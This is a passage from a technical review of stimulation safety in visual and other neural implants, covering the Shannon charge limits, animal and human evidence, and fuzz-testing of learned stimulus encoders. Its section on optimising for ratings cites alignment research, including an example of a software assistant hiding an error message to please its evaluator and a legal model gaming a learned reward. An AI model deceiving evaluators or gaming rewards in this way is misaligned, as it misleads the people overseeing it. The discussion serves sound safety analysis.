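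A limit on charge per electrode does not prevent seizures, because they also depend on how many neurons fire together and on the person's medical history. Rajan, Boback and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of chronic intracortical microstimulation on neural tissue*, found that too much simultaneous current caused rhythmic muscle contractions in monkeys, so they activated at most 12 electrodes per array at once. *Human perception of electrical stimulation on the surface of somatosensory cortex* reports no seizures in 17 stimulation sessions at charge densities below 57 microcoulombs per square centimetre, but 17 sessions are far too few to estimate the risk of daily use.

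Seizures can also follow surgery. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviews the BrainGate trial, in which 14 people with paralysis received electrode arrays in the brain. Two of them had seizures four days after the operation. Both had an earlier brain injury and had either not received preventive medication or had it interrupted. Earlier injury is also relevant to visual implants in the cortex, because some candidates lost their sight through a head injury.

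### The Shannon equation

The most widely used rule for avoiding tissue damage comes from a three-page paper, Shannon (1992), *A model of safe levels for electrical stimulation*. It states the limit as

log D = k − log Q

where D is the charge density in microcoulombs per square centimetre, Q is the charge per phase in microcoulombs, and the logarithms are to base 10. The constant k determines how strict the rule is. Researchers usually choose a value between 1.5 and 2, often 1.85. The equation is equivalent to D × Q = 10^k, so an electrode may deliver a large charge only if it spreads that charge over a large area.

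Since D is Q divided by the electrode's area, the largest charge allowed is

Q = √(area × 10^k)

With k = 1.85, 10^k is about 70.8. A disc 1 millimetre across has an area of 0.00785 square centimetres, so Q is the square root of 0.556, or about 0.75 microcoulombs. The table shows the results for this disc and two smaller ones, the last of which is the size of an Argus II electrode.

| Diameter of disc | Area (cm²) | Charge allowed per phase (μC) | Charge density (μC/cm²) |
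|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.00785 | 0.75 | 95 |
| 0.5 mm | 0.00196 | 0.37 | 190 |
| 0.2 mm | 0.00031 | 0.15 | 475 |

Halving the electrode's diameter halves the allowed charge but doubles the allowed charge density, because the area falls to a quarter. Raising k from 1.5 to 2 less than doubles the allowed charge for the 1-millimetre disc, from 0.50 to 0.89 microcoulombs. *Postsurgical Pathologies Associated with Intradural Electrical Stimulation in the Central Nervous System* rewrites the rule as a limit on current that is proportional to the diameter and inversely proportional to the pulse duration.

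Günter and colleagues give the equation with the same values of k but state both quantities in nanocoulombs instead of microcoulombs. An engineer who followed this version would limit the 1-millimetre disc to 0.75 nanocoulombs, a thousandth of the correct limit, and would probably find that the device did nothing. Kirin and colleagues' figures confirm that microcoulombs are correct. At their ceiling of 10 milliamperes, a pulse of 200 microseconds per phase delivers 2 microcoulombs. On a disc 3 millimetres across, this is 28.3 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Multiplying the two figures gives 56.6, and the logarithm of 56.6 is 1.75, the value of k they report.

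Günter and colleagues also mistakenly write that the allowed charge is proportional to the electrode's area when k is 1 and to its perimeter when k is 2. For a disc, the allowed charge is proportional to the diameter whatever the value of k.

### The evidence behind the equation and its limits

The equation summarises experiments on the brains of cats. *NeurostimML* (Li, Frederick and colleagues, 2024) gives the area of the electrodes as 0.01 to 0.5 square centimetres, so even the smallest had about 30 times the area of an Argus II disc. In the experiments that supplied most of the data, stimulation typically lasted about seven hours. The equation has no term for duration, so it sets the same limit for a few hours of stimulation as for ten years of daily use. It also leaves out pulse rate and the share of the day the device is on. Shannon acknowledged these gaps and presented the equation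 as a starting point for designing animal studies.

For very small electrodes that penetrate the brain, the equation can be too lenient. With k = 1.85, it allows about 38 nanocoulombs per phase for an electrode with an area of 2,000 square micrometres. Experiments in cats found damage at much lower charges, and researchers now often limit such electrodes to 4 nanocoulombs. But Rajan and colleagues delivered up to 20 nanocoulombs per phase through electrodes of about this size in three monkeys, for four hours a day, five days a week, over six months. A pathologist who did not know which electrodes had been active examined the tissue around their tips, and the stimulation had caused no detectable damage beyond that from the implants themselves. The electrodes' coating and the hours of use may explain why these results differ from those in cats.

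In other cases the equation seems too strict. Li and colleagues cite long-term cochlear stimulation at more than 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre that exceeded the Shannon limit without reducing auditory nerve function. The electrode material can also raise the charge density at which harmful chemical reactions begin. Wilks and colleagues expected patients to need charge densities far above those usually considered safe for bare platinum, so they coated their 1-millimetre discs with iridium oxide, which increases the surface available for passing charge. They then ran the discs on the bench for 27 weeks at about 600 microcoulombs per square centimetre, more than six times the density in the table, without clinically significant dissolution. The bench test included no neurons, so it could not assess harm from overactive ones.

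The Argus II does not fit the equation well, since one of its electrodes can deliver 0.3 microcoulombs per phase, twice the figure in the table. The equation comes from a different tissue and much larger electrodes, so an engineer cannot simply apply it to the retina, and the mismatch does not show that the implant is dangerous. *Pathology of damaging electrical stimulation in the retina* (2007) remarked that researchers had mostly studied whether retinal stimulation works and had done relatively little on whether it is safe.

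Vatsyayan and Dayeh proposed a more detailed model that predicts the voltage at the electrode surface from the electrode's material and size, the distance between contacts, the current and the pulse duration. They tested it in the brains of rats and pigs. Because it models chemistry, it can predict that a long pulse will split water, but not that a high pulse rate will exhaust the neurons. There may also be harm that neither model was designed to predict. *Spatial Transcriptomics as a Novel Approach to Redefine Electrical Stimulation Safety* points out that the experiments behind the Shannon equation looked for visible damage, such as shrunken neurons, but stimulation may change cells before any damage is visible under a microscope.

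### Predicting damage from 58 studies

Li and colleagues tried to include the missing factors by training a model on past experiments. They collected 385 combinations of stimulation settings from 58 studies published over 47 years. Each study had to report both the settings and an examination of the tissue. The researchers left out retinal stimulation, so their results do not apply directly to retinal implants.

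The researchers graded the damage from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The original studies supplied the grade for 60 per cent of the entries, and two of the researchers graded the rest without seeing each other's scores. They counted any grade above 1, the level expected around an electrode that is not switched on, as damaging. This gave 190 damaging and 195 non-damaging entries.

The best Shannon rule classified 63.9 per cent of the entries correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Most of its errors were damaging settings that it classified as safe. With k = 1.85, it made this error for 63 to 66 per cent of the damaging settings, depending on whether the researchers added the usual extra limits for large and very small electrodes. It classified only 7 to 9 per cent of the harmless settings as damaging.

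The researchers then trained several kinds of model on 308 entries and tested them on the other 77. They chose a random forest, which combines the votes of 19 decision trees. Its inputs include the shape, rate and duration of the pulses, the electrode's area, the hours of stimulation per day and the total charge per day. It classified 88.3 per cent of the test entries correctly. It missed one of the 33 damaging settings and flagged eight of the 44 harmless ones as damaging.

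The real advantage over the Shannon equation is probably smaller. The researchers split the entries at random, so settings from the same study, with the same animals and electrodes, could end up in both the training and the test set. A model can then score well by fitting patterns specific to that study. Holding out whole studies would be a fairer test. The researchers also chose the final model from hundreds of candidates partly by their scores on the test entries, which favours a model that scored well by chance.

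The model correctly classified 85 per cent of 27 settings from six further publications. But 22 of the 27 were harmless, so a model that labelled every setting safe would have scored 81 per cent. Five damaging settings are too few to show whether the model can detect damaging settings in a new device.

The collection is still strong evidence against relying on charge per phase and charge density alone. The average charge density was almost the same for damaging and non-damaging settings, at 248 and 239 microcoulombs per square centimetre, but the median total charge per day was 0.7 coulombs for damaging settings and 0.1 for the others. A user who compares two stimuli for a few seconds cannot judge a daily total from how the stimuli feel.

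### People who have had stimulation for years

Xing and colleagues summarise the longest human study of stimulation inside the cortex, which Greenspon and colleagues published in 2026. Five people with spinal cord injuries received stimulation in the brain area for touch over 2 to 10 years. They had the implants for a combined 27 years and received more than 170 million pulses in total. UPMC (2026), the medical centre in Pittsburgh that took part, reports no serious adverse events.

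The researchers recorded 53 sensations that continued after the stimulation had stopped, about one in every 23,000 trials. Most lasted less than ten seconds, and the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes. None was painful or needed treatment. The current needed to produce a sensation rose by an average of 3.67 microamperes a year, but the participant followed for ten years could still feel the stimulation at the end.

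These results are encouraging for carefully limited stimulation in short sessions. The five participants received 623 hours of stimulation in total, and one person using a device four hours a day would exceed that in just over five months. The study also followed predefined limits and stopping rules, so it does not show what happens if a learning algorithm is free to raise the current. The participants' reports cannot show whether the slow rise in the current needed came from scar tissue, worn electrodes or lost neurons.

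Examining implants after removal gives a more direct view, but only of the hardware. Xing and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 980 tiny electrodes that had been implanted in three people for between two and a half and six years. The study found damage to coatings, insulation, shafts and tips. How this damage related to electrical performance varied by electrode type, so a normal electrical reading does not guarantee that an electrode is intact.

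### Sensation as a warning

Skin is the easiest place to test whether sensation tracks injury, because researchers can inspect skin directly. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak, steady current through the skin to the brain. *Differential Modulation of Corticospinal Excitability by Different Current Densities* tested four current densities, all chosen to be safe, in 12 people. At the lowest, ten people felt nothing. At the highest, only one felt nothing, three felt burning by the end, and one quit. No adverse effects appeared during follow-up. Sensation increased with current density, but the burning did not indicate injury.

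The likely reason is that pain fibres in the skin respond to currents too weak or too brief to harm it. *Safety Aspects, Tolerability and Modeling of Retinofugal Alternating Current Stimulation* makes this point about a related technique and adds that tingling, itching and burning sensations need not mean local damage. These false alarms are useful because they give people time to react. *Prefrontal electrical stimulation in non-depressed reduces levels of reported negative affects* explains that charge building up under an electrode can feel warm or hot, and that burns are rare in controlled settings because the electrodes are easy to remove.

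Skin lesions still occur. *Skin Lesions as Signs of Neuroenhancement in Sport* cites a report of lesions in two women, aged 18 and 19, who had taken part in experiments with this kind of stimulation. *Modulation of Brain Activity with Noninvasive Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)* links more severe lesions to stronger current, higher skin resistance, longer sessions and a build-up of toxic reaction products. Sensation may be a poor guide to this build-up. At the second-lowest density in the 12-person experiment, the number of people who felt tingling fell from six at the start to one at the end, while the number who felt itching rose from none to six. To measure how reliably sensation predicts lesions, researchers would have to compare what people felt in sessions that caused lesions with what they felt in similar sessions that did not.

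The evidence is even weaker for implants. A direct test would record what users feel at each electrode and later examine the tissue around the same electrodes. Greenspon and colleagues' participants described their sensations, but they are still alive, so the tissue around their electrodes has not been examined. Studies of removed implants seldom include the surrounding tissue. The closest evidence to a direct test comes from Rajan and colleagues' monkeys. The cortex under their arrays had thinned to about 70 per cent of its normal thickness and lost some of its neurons, yet the animals picked up raisins, grapes and slices of apple as well as before. This evidence is limited because the implants, rather than the stimulation, caused the loss, and because monkeys cannot describe subtle numbness. Still, if losing nearly a third of the cortex's thickness does not affect performance on a grasping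 test, a user's satisfaction with a percept is unlikely to reveal the loss of a few cells around an electrode.

Sensation is more useful where current reaches muscles or pain fibres before it reaches a harmful level. Patients with a Barostim may feel pain, tight muscles or trouble breathing as the current rises, which limits how far clinicians can raise it. Side effects also limit the current in deep brain stimulation. Li and colleagues cite a regulatory limit of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre for contacts of 0.06 square centimetres. At the usual pulse duration, this corresponds to 30 milliamperes, but clinicians usually stop at a few milliamperes because of side effects. These effects depend on where the contact lies, so a contact far from such fibres may give no warning before the current becomes harmful.

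Users can also report problems around the implant. In BrainGate, 35 of the 68 device-related adverse events were irritation or other skin changes near the incision or the connector on the head, which a participant or carer can notice. A sudden change, such as a phosphene that lingers after the pulses stop or an electrode that no longer produces one, may have a harmless cause, but it gives the clinician a reason to pause stimulation and check the device.

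## Why optimising for ratings can increase unseen risk

A search that learns only from a user's answers has no information about harm the user cannot feel. This may not matter if the settings the user likes do little harm to the tissue. In other cases, searching for a better percept leads towards more harmful stimuli.

### A score with no term for harm

Let s be a stimulus, r(s) the rating a user would give it, and h(s) the harm it does to the tissue over the years. Human-in-the-loop optimisation looks for the stimulus that maximises r(s). A clinician who knew both functions would aim for something else, such as the maximum of

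r(s) − c × h(s)

where c is the drop in rating worth accepting to avoid one unit of harm. Leaving out h amounts to setting c to zero. Developers leave it out because they cannot measure h in a living user.

The user rates the percept, not the stimulus, so the rating of a stimulus s is r(s) = u(p(s)), where p(s) is the percept that s produces and u describes how much the user likes each percept. Two stimuli that produce the same percept get the same rating, even if one does far more harm. Training an encoder to reduce the error between the predicted percept and the target has the same problem, because stimuli with the same predicted percept have the same error.

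An incomplete score does not always lead to a bad choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every option still ranks the options correctly. Likewise, leaving out h would not change the ranking if all the stimuli a device could deliver were equally harmful. The risk depends on how much harm varies among the stimuli that score well.

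### Stimuli that look alike

Suppose that the brightness of a phosphene depends only on the pulse's amplitude multiplied by the square root of its duration. This is a simplification to keep the arithmetic easy, not a measured law. Under this rule, the three pulses in the table would produce equally bright phosphenes.

| Pulse duration | Amplitude | Amplitude × √duration | Charge per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
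| 0.1 ms | 200 μA | 63 | 20 nC |
| 0.4 ms | 100 μA | 63 | 40 nC |
| 1.6 ms | 50 μA | 63 | 80 nC |

A pulse four times as long needs half the amplitude but delivers twice the charge. For a fixed brightness b, the amplitude is b / √duration and the charge is b × √duration. A user would have no preference among the three pulses, so no number of comparisons would steer the search towards the one with the least charge. A limit on current alone could make things worse. For example, a cap of 150 microamperes would rule out the 0.1-millisecond pulse, which delivers the least charge, and allow the other two. A limit on heat would not separate the pulses either, because the heat per phase is proportional to amplitude squared times duration, which is the same for all three.

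The forward model that Granley and colleagues used to train their encoder also allows charge to rise with little visible effect. In the model, pulse duration affects a phosphene's elongation but not its brightness or size. For a simulated patient in whom this effect is as weak as the model allows, lengthening the pulse from 0.45 to 1.8 milliseconds per phase at the same amplitude would change a phosphene from 80 to 85 per cent as wide as it is long. Few users would notice, but the charge per phase would be four times as high. If the target had rounder dots, training would favour the longer pulse even for this tiny improvement.

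If the score hardly changes with pulse duration, the duration the network learns can depend on arbitrary factors such as its starting values. In *Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses*, Granley, Relic and Beyeler (2022) adjusted an earlier encoder's outputs so that its initial stimuli would fall in a reasonable range. This may keep the pulses moderate, but nothing in the training objective ensures they stay that way.

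### Better percepts that need more charge

Charge can also rise because more of it improves the percept. In the forward model of Granley and colleagues, doubling the part of brightness that depends on amplitude takes 3.1 to 5.2 times as much current, depending on the patient. At a fixed pulse duration, charge per phase rises by the same factor, and the product of charge and charge density per phase, which the Shannon equation limits, rises 9 to 27 times. Making phosphenes rounder by reducing their elongation by a fifth takes a pulse 1.6 to 9.3 times as long, and charge rises by the same factor if the amplitude stays the same.

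An encoder can also make phosphenes brighter by raising the frequency, which leaves the charge per phase unchanged but increases the total charge per day. In the animal studies that Li and colleagues collected, damaging settings delivered much more total charge per day than harmless ones.

Ratings can push current upwards. For the cortical implant user in Küçükoğlu and colleagues' study, the algorithm soon settled close to the 500-microampere limit. But better percepts do not always need more charge. Beyeler and colleagues kept the current constant, and their search still found pulse timings that made phosphenes easier to detect. Ratings also stop improving once a percept is bright enough, because an encoder has a target brightness and overshooting it increases the error. The pressure towards high charge is therefore probably greatest in people with dim phosphenes, who need the most current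 to reach the same brightness.

### Errors in the forward model

An encoder learns from predicted percepts, so if the forward model wrongly predicts a good percept for an unusual stimulus, training moves the encoder towards producing that stimulus. Granley, Relic and Beyeler describe this problem in surrogate models, neural networks that imitate a slower forward model. They trained each surrogate on 50,000 percepts from randomly chosen stimuli. A surrogate can be accurate for nearly all such stimuli and still wrongly predict good percepts for unusual ones, which an encoder can then learn to produce.

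The researchers also rewrote the forward model to run up to 5,000 times faster so that they could train an encoder without a surrogate. This avoids errors from the surrogate, but the forward model still differs from the patient. Granley and colleagues warn in their later study that an encoder might learn to exploit that difference too.

Their formulas contain an obvious error of this kind, because they treat frequency and pulse duration as separate inputs and predict a percept for any combination. At 100 pulses per second, each pulse has 10 milliseconds, so a pulse with two 6-millisecond phases does not fit. The formulas still predict a phosphene of normal brightness, rounder than one from a short pulse. No device could deliver this stimulus, but *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that encoders trained only for percept quality specify impossible and over-limit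 pulses.

An error in the forward model often does no harm beyond a poor percept, which the user can reject. But such errors are dangerous because they push the encoder towards long pulses and high rates that nobody has tested for safety.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied when an incomplete objective is certain to do damage. In their model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world. A machine maximises an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are scarce, so beyond a certain point, more of one attribute means less of another.

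"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. A further theorem shows that the person's overall utility must fall below any chosen level under two conditions. First, the minimum of at least one omitted attribute has to be low enough. Second, the feasible states at or above a given level of utility have to form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee compactness.

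Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first and later falls, so a short trial would show only the rise.

For an implant, the attributes could be percept quality and tissue health, with only percept quality in the objective. Compactness is plausible, because percepts can improve only so much and no patient would accept unlimited damage in return. Whether the minimum for tissue health is low enough depends on the device. Without a cap on charge, the device could deliver enough to kill the cells around an electrode. A cap that protects the tissue would raise that minimum, so disaster would no longer be guaranteed.

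The assumption about scarce resources fits less well. It implies that the machine can always improve its score by sacrificing some tissue health. This may be true while phosphenes are too dim, but not once they are bright enough. Severe damage would also eventually spoil the percept, because dead neurons do not respond to stimulation. The theorem therefore does not prove that tuning an implant by ratings must end in injury, but it does give engineers a reason to check whether extra charge would still improve the score when the optimisation stops.

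The theorem also does not cover stimuli that look the same to the person, where giving up tissue health gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat wasteful machines separately. If a machine might sacrifice a large amount of an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. For a more hopeful result, they assume the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes no more than its gains require. An encoder that chose the 1.6-millisecond pulse in the toy example would violate this assumption, because the 0.1-millisecond pulse gives the same percept with a quarter of the charge.

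They propose two remedies. One is to keep the omitted attributes constant, which Beyeler and colleagues roughly did by fixing the current. The other is for the person to check the state of the world regularly and change the objective when necessary. An implant user could not do this alone, because the user sees the phosphenes but not the tissue and would not know when to step in.

### Evaluators who see only the percept

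*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses learning from people who see only part of what they judge. In one example, a software assistant fails to install a program and hides the error message. The evaluator sees a clean log and may prefer it to one that shows the error.

Let G(s) be the true value of a full course of events s. The evaluator sees only an observation o and has some belief about which events could have led to it. When asked to compare two observations, the evaluator compares the average of G under that belief. The learning system assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns

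G_obs(s) = the average of G over the events that the evaluator thinks could explain o

and then looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs. This is the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

Lang and colleagues prove a theorem for cases where events fully determine what the evaluator observes. Suppose the learned policy looks best to the evaluator but is not, and a truly best policy does not look best. The learned policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than the truly best policy, and the evaluator overestimates it by more than they overestimate the truly best policy. In overjustification, it performs worse than the truly best policy, but the evaluator underestimates it by less. The software assistant would be overjustifying if it filled the log with detail the evaluator did not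 want in order to show that an installation had worked.

An encoder would show deceptive inflation if it used a damaging charge to produce a brighter phosphene and the user, assuming the tissue was fine, rated it highly. The term does not imply intent. Overjustification is easier to imagine in a spinal cord stimulator. Suppose the most effective setting causes no sensation, and the user concludes that the device is off. In quick comparisons, the user would then prefer a setting that tingles, even if it relieved less pain.

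The theorem's conditions hold only partly for an implant. The same stimulus does not always produce the same percept, so observations are partly random. The theorem also describes the result of unlimited comparisons, and it assumes that evaluators try to judge the overall value of what happened. A user who says which phosphene looks more like an eight is not judging safety, so the answers contain even less information about harm than the theorem assumes.

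This theorem also does not cover pulses that look alike. In the toy example, the pulse with the least charge is truly the best, but it ties for the best appearance. The theorem requires a truly best policy that does not look best, so it does not determine which pulse the system will choose.

Another of Lang and colleagues' results does cover such ties. Even a system that knew exactly what the evaluator believed and had unlimited comparisons could fail to identify G, because several versions of G can lead to the same answers. Suppose the user thinks a short pulse and a long pulse are equally likely to have caused a particular phosphene. If the short pulse is worth 10 and the long one 4, the user's answers will reflect the average, 7. The answers would be the same if the values were swapped. The comparisons therefore cannot show which pulse is safer, and that information has to come from elsewhere,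 such as animal experiments or measurements at the electrode.

Knowing what the evaluator cannot see still helps. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback was not enough to determine the value of hiding errors, and the system still hid them.

### When optimisation goes too far

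A learned score can also be wrong about the things it is supposed to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues about optimising language models against such a score. As training moved a model further from its starting behaviour, the learned score kept rising, but the true score rose only up to a certain distance, then levelled off or fell.

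*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a sharp decline in the accuracy of a model trained to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the learned reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. Of 320 questions tested after the full training, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before, and improved on only four. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more professional.

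Checking the score before optimisation may not reveal the problem. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots that learn from a visual reward model, found that evaluation could hide the model's errors on the cases that optimisation makes more common. Testing a forward model for an implant only on ordinary stimuli could miss errors in the same way.

A decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes other possible patterns, including steady improvement and an early decline followed by recovery. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, although each round helps less than the one before. For an implant, new comparisons could correct a score that misjudges percepts, but would not correct one that leaves out tissue damage, because the user's new answers would leave it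 out too.

### How much pressure each stage applies

A few dozen comparisons may be too few to push a device far towards harm. In Granley and colleagues' method, the comparisons change only the 13 patient parameters, each within fixed bounds. If every encoder within those bounds produced safe stimuli, no series of answers could lead to a harmful stimulus.

Aouad and colleagues give a formula that helps to put a number on this. In a simplified model where every comparison is relevant, the average gain from M comparisons is at most

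σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2M))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores across all options. A separate limit on how far the system may move from its starting behaviour can reduce the gain further. With the 60 comparisons that Schoinas and colleagues used in each condition, the maximum is 3.1 standard deviations. With 300,000, the size of Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset, it is 5.2. The formula assumes that the options are unrelated, whereas a Gaussian process applies each answer to similar options, so it is only a rough guide for implants.

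The formula limits how much the user can gain, but not how much harm the chosen option does. If harm and rating were only weakly related, though, modest selection would increase harm only modestly. Suppose both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3 across the available encoders. An encoder rated 3.1 standard deviations above average would then be, on average, about 0.9 standard deviations above average in harm. That might be acceptable if all the available encoders were well within safe limits.

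In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) provide some theoretical support for limiting optimisation pressure. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable system with an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information. Those conditions hardly fit an implant. In their setting, random behaviour is safe and safe outcomes are extremely hard to specify, but random currents can injure tissue, and an engineer can write a charge limit in one line. Their Goldilocks' Law is more relevant. It states that however little information the designer supplies, there is some objective that improves on the starting point if the system optimises it gently enough, but it does not specify how gently.

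Training an encoder offers far more opportunity than a user's comparisons to find stimuli that the forward model gets wrong. Granley and colleagues used batches of 256 examples, so a single training step evaluated more percepts than the 150 that a user sees in 75 comparisons. Each step also adjusted all 45 million of the network's weights to reduce the error.

Training also determines which pulse the encoder delivers when several would produce similar-looking percepts. If the trained encoder uses long pulses with needlessly high charge, the user's comparisons are unlikely to correct it, because shorter pulses would look no better. Comparisons can partly correct errors in the forward model, since the user sees the real percept and can reject a bad one, but they don't protect against a harmful stimulus that looks good.

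Either stage can increase charge to make phosphenes brighter, and here a few of the user's answers may be enough. Two of the 13 parameters describe how strongly brightness depends on amplitude. If the encoder uses amplitude alone, moving both from the most sensitive to the least sensitive end of their ranges multiplies the amplitude needed for one unit of brightness by about nine. The encoder would probably raise the amplitude less than this, because higher amplitudes also enlarge the phosphenes and it can use frequency instead. Still, a user with dim phosphenes could move the search a long way towards higher amplitudes by choosing the brighter option each time. An engineer who tested the encoder only with average patient parameters might never see the stimuli this user would receive.

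## Testing whether learned encoders exceed safety limits

Granley and colleagues recognised that their retinal encoder might produce unconventional stimuli with adverse effects, but noted that most devices have built-in control software (firmware) that keeps stimuli within approved limits. Schoinas and colleagues thought the method would need more checks before blind people try it.

In December 2025, Downing and colleagues automatically altered input images, fed them to retinal and cortical encoders, and counted how often the resulting stimuli exceeded a safety limit. Two of the five researchers, Jacob Granley and Michael Beyeler, had helped build the retinal encoder. In March 2026 the group published an extended version of the study in the *Journal of Neural Engineering*, adding a comparison with ordinary testing and an analysis of how far stimuli exceeded the limits.

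### Four limits on a stimulus

The retinal encoder sets an amplitude, a pulse duration and a frequency for each of 225 electrodes. The cortical encoder sets only amplitudes, for 60 electrodes of a Utah array, and keeps the other two numbers fixed. Downing and colleagues count a violation whenever one of these inequalities holds:

- timing: 2 × pulse duration > 1000 / frequency
- charge: amplitude × pulse duration > charge limit
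- total current: sum of all amplitudes > current limit
- active electrodes: number of electrodes with an amplitude above zero > electrode limit

Pulse duration is in milliseconds, so 1000 divided by the frequency is the time available for both phases of a pulse. The timing and charge limits apply to each electrode separately, and the other two apply to the whole implant.

Unlike the other violations, a timing violation specifies a stimulus that no device could deliver, so what reaches the tissue would depend on how the device handles the command.

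| Limit | Retina | Cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per phase | 0.628 microcoulombs | 20.4 nanocoulombs |
| Total current | 6 milliamperes | 3.6 milliamperes |
| Active electrodes | 100 | 30 |

The researchers chose these values from published studies, regulatory documents and the advice of clinical experts. The retinal charge limit comes from the surgeon's manual for the Argus II. It is about four times what the Shannon equation with k = 1.85 allows for an Argus II electrode, although that equation may not apply to the retina. The simulated electrodes are 150 micrometres across, compared with 200 for the Argus II, so the same charge produces 1.8 times the charge density. A limit that matched the Argus II's charge density would be about 0.35 microcoulombs. Using that stricter limit could only have increased the number of charge violations found.

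Downing and colleagues call the cortical limits conservative, which is debatable. The limit here is 20 nanocoulombs, but many researchers allow only 4 for small electrodes that penetrate the brain. However, Rajan and colleagues detected no damage from stimulation in monkeys at up to 20 nanocoulombs.

### How the search works

Software engineers find rare failures by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically altered inputs and recording what goes wrong. Downing and colleagues adapted fuzzing to encoders. Their method works without access to a network's weights, so an outside tester could use it on a manufacturer's secret model.

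The search starts from a few images, called seeds. It picks one and makes ten copies, each with a random change such as a shift, a rotation, a blur, added noise or a different brightness. The encoder converts each copy into a stimulus, and the program checks the stimulus against the four limits and records any violation. If a copy leads to new behaviour, it becomes a seed too, so later changes can build on it. The more often a seed has been used, the less likely the search is to pick it again, but the probability never reaches zero.

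To decide what counts as new behaviour, the search uses a coverage measure, which divides the possible results into bins:

coverage = bins filled so far / all bins

A copy becomes a seed only if it fills an empty bin. Two ways of defining the bins worked best.

The first, VO-KMVP, divides each requested value by its limit, so a ratio above 1 is a violation. The retinal implant has two ratios for each electrode (timing and charge) and two for the whole array (total current and active electrodes), for a total of 452. If each ratio had ten bins, there would be 4,520 bins. Suppose the charge on one electrode has so far reached at most 0.9 times the limit, and an altered image raises it to 1.3 times. That image fills a new bin and becomes a seed for further changes, which may push the charge higher still.

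The second measure, VO-KMOC, does not use the limits. It favours varied stimuli, unlike VO-KMVP, which favours stimuli close to or beyond a limit. For each of the encoder's output numbers (675 for the retinal implant), VO-KMOC divides the range of values found on a sample of images into bins. An image fills a new bin if, for example, it produces a long pulse on an electrode that has so far had only short ones.

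### Comparing search strategies

Counting violations alone would be a poor way to compare searches. A program could find one image that leads to an impossible pulse, change a few pixels thousands of times, and report thousands of violations that all reveal the same fault. Downing and colleagues tried a strategy much like this, and it found by far the most violations for both implants, but also the least varied ones.

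They therefore scored each strategy on how many violations it found and how much these varied, both in the images that caused them and in their pattern across the electrodes. They compared their six new coverage measures with five existing ones, which track the activity of units inside the network, and with four simple strategies that use no coverage measure. Every strategy had the same computing time and ran six times, three starting from images like those the encoder was trained on and three starting from ordinary photographs.

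The researchers repeated the comparison, lowering one limit at a time by 10 per cent, since some patients may tolerate less than others. The table gives the combined scores, where a score near 1 is about as good as the best result with the original limits. The ranking of the strategies did not change.

| Strategy | Retina | Cortex |
|---|---|---|
| VO-KMVP | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| VO-KMOC | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
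| Best simple strategy | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Best measure of internal activity | 0.32 | 0.40 to 0.41 |

The new coverage measures were clearly better for the retinal encoder. For the cortical encoder, the choice of measure mattered little, because a search that kept every altered image as a seed did nearly as well.

The comparison also favours the new measures in two ways. The researchers tuned the number of bins for their own measures in pilot runs, based on the violations found, but took the settings for the existing measures from earlier work. The variety score rewards violations of differing severity on different electrodes, which is close to what VO-KMVP searches for. These advantages make the ranking less certain, but they do not cast doubt on the violations, which anyone can check by feeding a recorded image to the encoder again.

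### Violations by the retinal encoders

Downing and colleagues used VO-KMVP to test six versions of the retinal encoder. The original produced more than 500,000 timing and charge violations combined, so many that the researchers left it out of their charts. The second was trained on more data, and its pulse duration also influences amplitude. The other four are variants of the second. Three were penalized during training for long pulses, high frequencies or both, and the last had a fixed cap on frequency. *End-to-end learning of safe stimulation parameters for cortical neuroprosthetic vision* (2025) also builds safety constraints into training.

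| Retinal encoder | Validation error | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0500 | More than 500,000 (timing and charge) |
| Revised | 0.0625 | Far fewer; the baseline for the rows below |
| Revised, penalty on pulse duration | 0.0703 | Less charge, more total current |
| Revised, penalty on frequency | 0.0537 | Fewer overall |
| Revised, both penalties | 0.0592 | Less timing, more charge |
| Revised, cap on frequency | 0.0628 | Largest drop in timing |

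The original encoder probably did so badly because nothing in its training discouraged very long pulses. A long enough pulse breaks both the timing and charge limits. The revised encoder links pulse duration to amplitude, which may have prevented more violations than any of the penalties did. The larger training set might also have helped, but no experiment separated the effects of these two changes.

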